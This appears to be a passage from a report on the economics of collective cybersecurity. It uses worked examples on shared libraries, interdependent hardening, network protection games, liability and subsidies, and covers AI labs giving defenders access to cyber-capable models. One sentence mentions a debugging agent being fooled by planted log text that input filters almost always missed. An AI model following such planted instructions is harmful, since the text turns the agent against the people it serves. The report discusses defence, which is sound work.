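With total effort, firms can underspend by a large amount, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 firms use a library, and a breach through it would cost each of them $400,000. If they spend $x$ altogether on securing it, in units of $100,000, the chance of a breach is $1/(1+x)$. A firm acting alone minimises $x + 4/(1+x)$, so it spends $100,000. Another dollar would then save any other firm less than a dollar, so the rest spend nothing. Acting together, the firms would minimise $x + 400/(1+x)$, so they would spend $1.9 million.

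| | Total spending | Chance of a breach | Average cost per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm decides alone | $100,000 | 50% | $201,000 |
| The firms decide together | $1,900,000 | 5% | $39,000 |

Adding firms widens the gap, because the best joint spending rises while actual spending stays at $100,000. If one firm has more to lose than the others, it pays for everything. Varian points out that this may be the wrong firm to pay. A bank with a lot at stake could end up auditing code that the library's own maintainers could check for much less.

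In the weakest-link case, extra spending by one firm is useless unless the others match it, so 100 identical firms can reach the best joint level without any help. But they can also get stuck at a lower level, since no firm gains by spending more than the rest. When firms' stakes differ, the firm that gains least for its money sets the level for everyone. If a breach would cost one firm $900,000 and another $400,000, each stops at $100,000, although the best joint plan is for each to spend about $155,000.

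Varian treats best shot like total effort, with the firm that has the most to gain doing all the work. In this example, however, the smaller firm could end up doing it all. If the smaller firm has already spent $100,000, the larger one expects to lose $450,000 by relying on that work. Doing better work of its own would cost the larger firm $200,000 and leave an expected loss of $300,000, for a total of $500,000.

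### A measure that both firms decline

Firms can also endanger each other directly, when an intruder in one crosses into another. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) calls this the interdependent security problem. Its main example is airlines deciding whether to screen luggage. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag from another airline.

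Suppose the company and a business partner have linked their response systems. An intruder breaks directly into an unhardened firm with probability $p = 0.2$. The probability that an intruder enters through one unhardened firm and harms the other is $q = 0.1$. Both probabilities come from Kunreuther and Heal. A firm that suffers either kind of intrusion loses $L$ = $1 million, and a second intrusion adds no further loss. Hardening costs $240,000 and stops direct break-ins, but not intruders who arrive from the partner. The table gives the company's expected cost, including any hardening.

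| | Partner hardens | Partner does not harden |
|---|---|---|
| Company hardens | $240,000 | $340,000 |
| Company does not harden | $200,000 | $280,000 |

The company does better not to harden, whatever its partner does. The same is true for the partner, so neither hardens, and each has an expected cost of $280,000 when both could have had $240,000. The same thing happens at any price between $200,000 and $280,000.

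If hardening costs $185,000, the company gains by hardening only if its partner does too. Hardening then lowers its total cost from $200,000 to $185,000, but if the partner doesn't harden, it raises the total from $280,000 to $285,000. The firms may settle on both hardening or on neither hardening, and in either case neither gains by changing its choice alone. A reliable promise from the partner to harden would therefore be enough for the company to harden too. If hardening cost $240,000, the company would still prefer to break its own promise to harden, even if the partner kept its promise.

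The incentive gets weaker as more firms connect. A bomb can destroy only one plane, but an intruder in one computer can reach all the others. If none of the other $n-1$ firms hardens, the most that a firm will pay to harden is

$$pL(1-q)^{n-1}.$$

This is $180,000 for two firms, about $77,000 for ten and about $1,100 for fifty. For airlines it stays near $181,000 regardless of how many there are, because each dangerous bag can reach only one of them.

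### When each node chooses its own defence

The shape of the network also affects who is willing to pay for protection. In one version of Dziubiński and Goyal's network game, each node decides whether to protect itself. A node that the attacker removes gets nothing, and the surviving nodes in each piece of the network share that piece's value equally.

Protecting one node blocks a whole separator, so its members' choices are substitutes, and each member would rather another paid for protection. Choices across separators reinforce one another, because protecting one node is of little use if the attacker can split the network somewhere else.

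In the four-node star, which is worth 16 when intact, the hub's share is 4. If protection costs 5 and an attack costs 8, a single owner of the network would protect the hub and keep 16 − 5 = 11. The hub acting alone would have to pay 5 to keep 4, so it declines. The attacker then removes it, leaving a network worth 3. In a star of 100 nodes with protection costing 101, the network is worth 9,899 after paying for protection, but 99 if the hub is left unprotected. The ratio between these two values grows without limit as the star grows. A small open-source project that thousands of firms depend on is in much the same position as the hub.

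Two defenders who each run a hub can both leave it unprotected, even when both would gain if they both protected their hubs. Suppose the two hubs are linked, each serves four other nodes, an attack costs 20 and protecting a hub costs 7. If both defenders protect their hubs, the network keeps its full value of 100, and each defender's share of 10 covers the cost. If only one does, the attacker removes the other hub and the protected hub's share falls to 5, which is less than the cost of protection, so neither defender wants to go first. If neither hub is protected, the attacker removes both and leaves a value of 8, compared with 86 after protection costs if both had been protected.

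Defenders who choose separately can also protect too much. In an 11-node network that Dziubiński and Goyal describe, five separators of two nodes each have one node in common. Protecting the shared node blocks all five. But if it stays unprotected, the other node in each separator may protect itself, so that five nodes are protected when one would have been enough.

### Liability, standards and joint funds

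Liability makes a firm pay for the harm it causes to others. If the company had to cover its partner's losses from intruders who came through its systems, failing to harden those systems when its partner had hardened its own would cost the company $300,000, so it would buy the $240,000 measure. Kunreuther and Heal doubt that this is practical, because proving where a loss began is slow and expensive. After a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988, investigators needed months to trace the bomb to a bag transferred from another flight.

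In total-effort cases, Varian would charge the whole loss to whoever can prevent it most cheaply, which for a commercial model is usually the vendor. But customers who expect full compensation have no reason to take care themselves, and a large enough payment could even make it profitable to be harmed. In weakest-link cases, where customers' care matters too, he recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a level of care and only a party that falls below it pays. Liability fits volunteer projects poorly because the maintainers could not pay and might stop working on the project.

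Insurance doesn't solve the problem if each firm has its own insurer. If the company hardens but its partner doesn't, the company's insurer saves only $180,000 and will not cut the premium by more than that. A single insurer covering both firms could require both to harden.

A required standard gets both firms to harden if somebody enforces it. In the two-firm example, a fine of just over $60,000 would also work, and neither firm would end up paying it because both would harden. A subsidy with the same effect would cost more than $120,000. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an industry association could enforce the standard. For instance, airlines could refuse bags from any airline that does not screen them, and firms could likewise refuse connections from partners that have not hardened.

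But a uniform standard can waste money. Making 100 firms repeat the same audit of a library would cost far more than paying the best auditor to do it once. Standards can also require the wrong thing. A rule that every debugging agent must have an input filter would have done little to stop Shah's planted log text, which the filters almost always missed.

Joint funding suits shared libraries better. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits run Patch the Planet, which helps open-source projects fix flaws. ITPro reports that more than 30 projects have signed up, including cURL and Python. But outside money can replace what users would have spent. In the library example, an $80,000 grant leads the one paying firm to cut its own contribution from $100,000 to $20,000, and the library is no safer. A grant makes the library safer only if it exceeds what the firms would have spent without it.

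The order in which the firms pledge also affects how much they spend. If the firm with $900,000 at stake goes first, it can pledge nothing and leave the firm with $400,000 at stake to spend $100,000. If the firm with $400,000 at stake goes first and pledges nothing, the other spends $200,000. Varian therefore advises letting the party with the least to gain go first.

### Subsidising a few committed defenders

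A funder may not need to pay everyone. In the two-firm example with a price of $185,000, one firm will harden whatever the other does if it receives a subsidy of just over $5,000, and the other then hardens without a subsidy. Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in *Interdependent Security*, look for conditions under which a group of firms can tip the rest from a poor outcome to a good one. They find that the smallest group that can do this is also the cheapest to pay for. At a price of $240,000, though, one firm can't tip the other, because each prefers to stay unhardened even after the other has hardened.

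*Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, May 2026) simulates a similar policy for AI defence tools. The model has 100 attackers, who choose whether to attack, and 100 defenders, who choose between strong, expensive protection and weak, cheap protection. Attackers and defenders tend to copy members of their own group who are doing better. A few committed defenders, such as government agencies, always choose strong protection, and a subsidy can cover their costs. The table gives averages over 10,000 games with randomly chosen costs and benefits.

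| Committed defenders | Strong protection | Attack attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 39.3% | 13.4% |
| 6, no subsidy | 80.6% | 37.5% | 10.8% |
| 6, with subsidy | 99.8% | 36.0% | 8.8% |
| All 100, no subsidy | 100% | 36.2% | 9.1% |

Six subsidised defenders do as well as 100 unsubsidised ones, and successful attacks fall by about a third. But results varied widely between games, and the standard deviation of successful attacks with no committed defenders was 12.4 percentage points, larger than the fall of 4.6 points. The attack figures also seem to cover only games in which attackers gain less from attacking strong protection than weak protection, a condition that favours the policy.

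The way the subsidy works in the model is also a concern, because defenders copy strongly protected firms that do well on average, even though a firm that copies them pays the full price. Real firms would probably notice the difference. By the model's formula, subsidising six defenders raises the average payoff of strong protection by only 6% of its cost, which seems too little to explain a jump from 81% to almost 100%.

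Bashir and colleagues also report that subsidising ten defenders raises average defender welfare from 0.274 to 0.315. That gain of 0.041 equals the ten payments of 0.41 averaged over all 100 defenders, so in this example the defenders gain only what somebody else paid. These results all come from simulations that use no data from real organisations and assume attackers never develop new methods. They support trying such a subsidy on a small scale, but they aren't enough to decide how many defenders a government should fund.

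### Access to strong models

AI laboratories have begun to give selected defenders early or cheaper access to models that they restrict for everyone else. These models can find and exploit flaws, so they would also help attackers. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, began in May 2026 and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue provides GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red provides specialised models for riskier work such as developing exploits (Morris, *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI*).

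Much of the access goes through security companies. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 partners, including CrowdStrike, Cisco and Accenture, that can use the models in their own products and services without giving customers the models themselves. Safeguards vary with the work and include identity checks, agreed limits on what a partner may test, logging and human oversight.

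In September OpenAI added support for defenders with little money, promising $1 billion in subsidised access, starting in the United States (OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). The access is meant for organisations such as water systems, electricity providers and local governments, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI says verified government bodies get Blue at half price but pay the standard price for Red. A pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of American public bodies, adds training and hands-on help (Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services*). Cyber Daily's *OpenAI launches Project Glasswing rival, Daybreak* (2026) compares OpenAI's programme with Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic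 has distributed its Mythos model to selected organisations.

These announcements contain little evidence about whether the programmes work. OpenAI's description of the partner programme gives no figures for flaws fixed or attacks prevented. Utilities that together serve more than half the US population, from 40 states and the District of Columbia, attended one of OpenAI's meetings. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that this figure measures attendance. A better test would give similar organisations access at different times and compare how quickly they fix serious flaws before and after they get it.

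The main objection is that favoured access leaves smaller defenders exposed. Bashir and colleagues cite an estimate that small and medium-sized firms face nearly half of all cyberattacks, and many of these firms cannot afford advanced tools or specialist staff. Attackers may also turn to them once larger targets are better protected. In an earlier version of their paper, Kunreuther and Heal give the example of a burglar choosing among several identical houses, who avoids any with an alarm sign. If an attacker will hit one of ten firms and five visibly get strong protection, the risk to each of the other five rises from 10% to 20%.

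OpenAI has said that it does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" (CyberScoop), but it still has to approve each user. It also warns in *Apply for Daybreak access credits* that applying guarantees neither funding nor access to a model. Small firms can benefit through a partner's products if they can afford them. But as more firms rely on the same few vendors and models, a single shared flaw could harm more of them.

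Whether small defenders lose out depends largely on how the defenders favoured with access to a strong model use it. A vendor that uses it to fix a flaw in a shared library makes everyone who installs the fix safer, but if a bank uses it only to guard its own network, attackers may move on to someone else. Where an attacker can enter through the least protected of several connected firms, giving the best-protected firm a stronger model achieves very little, so the subsidy should go to the weakest firm first. For the company, that may be a small supplier with access to its update channel.
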